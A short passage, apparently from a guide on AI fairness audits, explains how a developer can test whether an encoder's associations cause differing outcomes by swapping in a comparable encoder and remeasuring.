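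If the audit finds a difference in outcomes, the developer can test whether the encoder's associations cause it. For example, the developer can replace the encoder with one that has a weaker association but similar accuracy, keep everything else the same and measure the outcomes again. If the difference remains, the cause is probably something else, such as the prompts, the threshold or the data used for later training.
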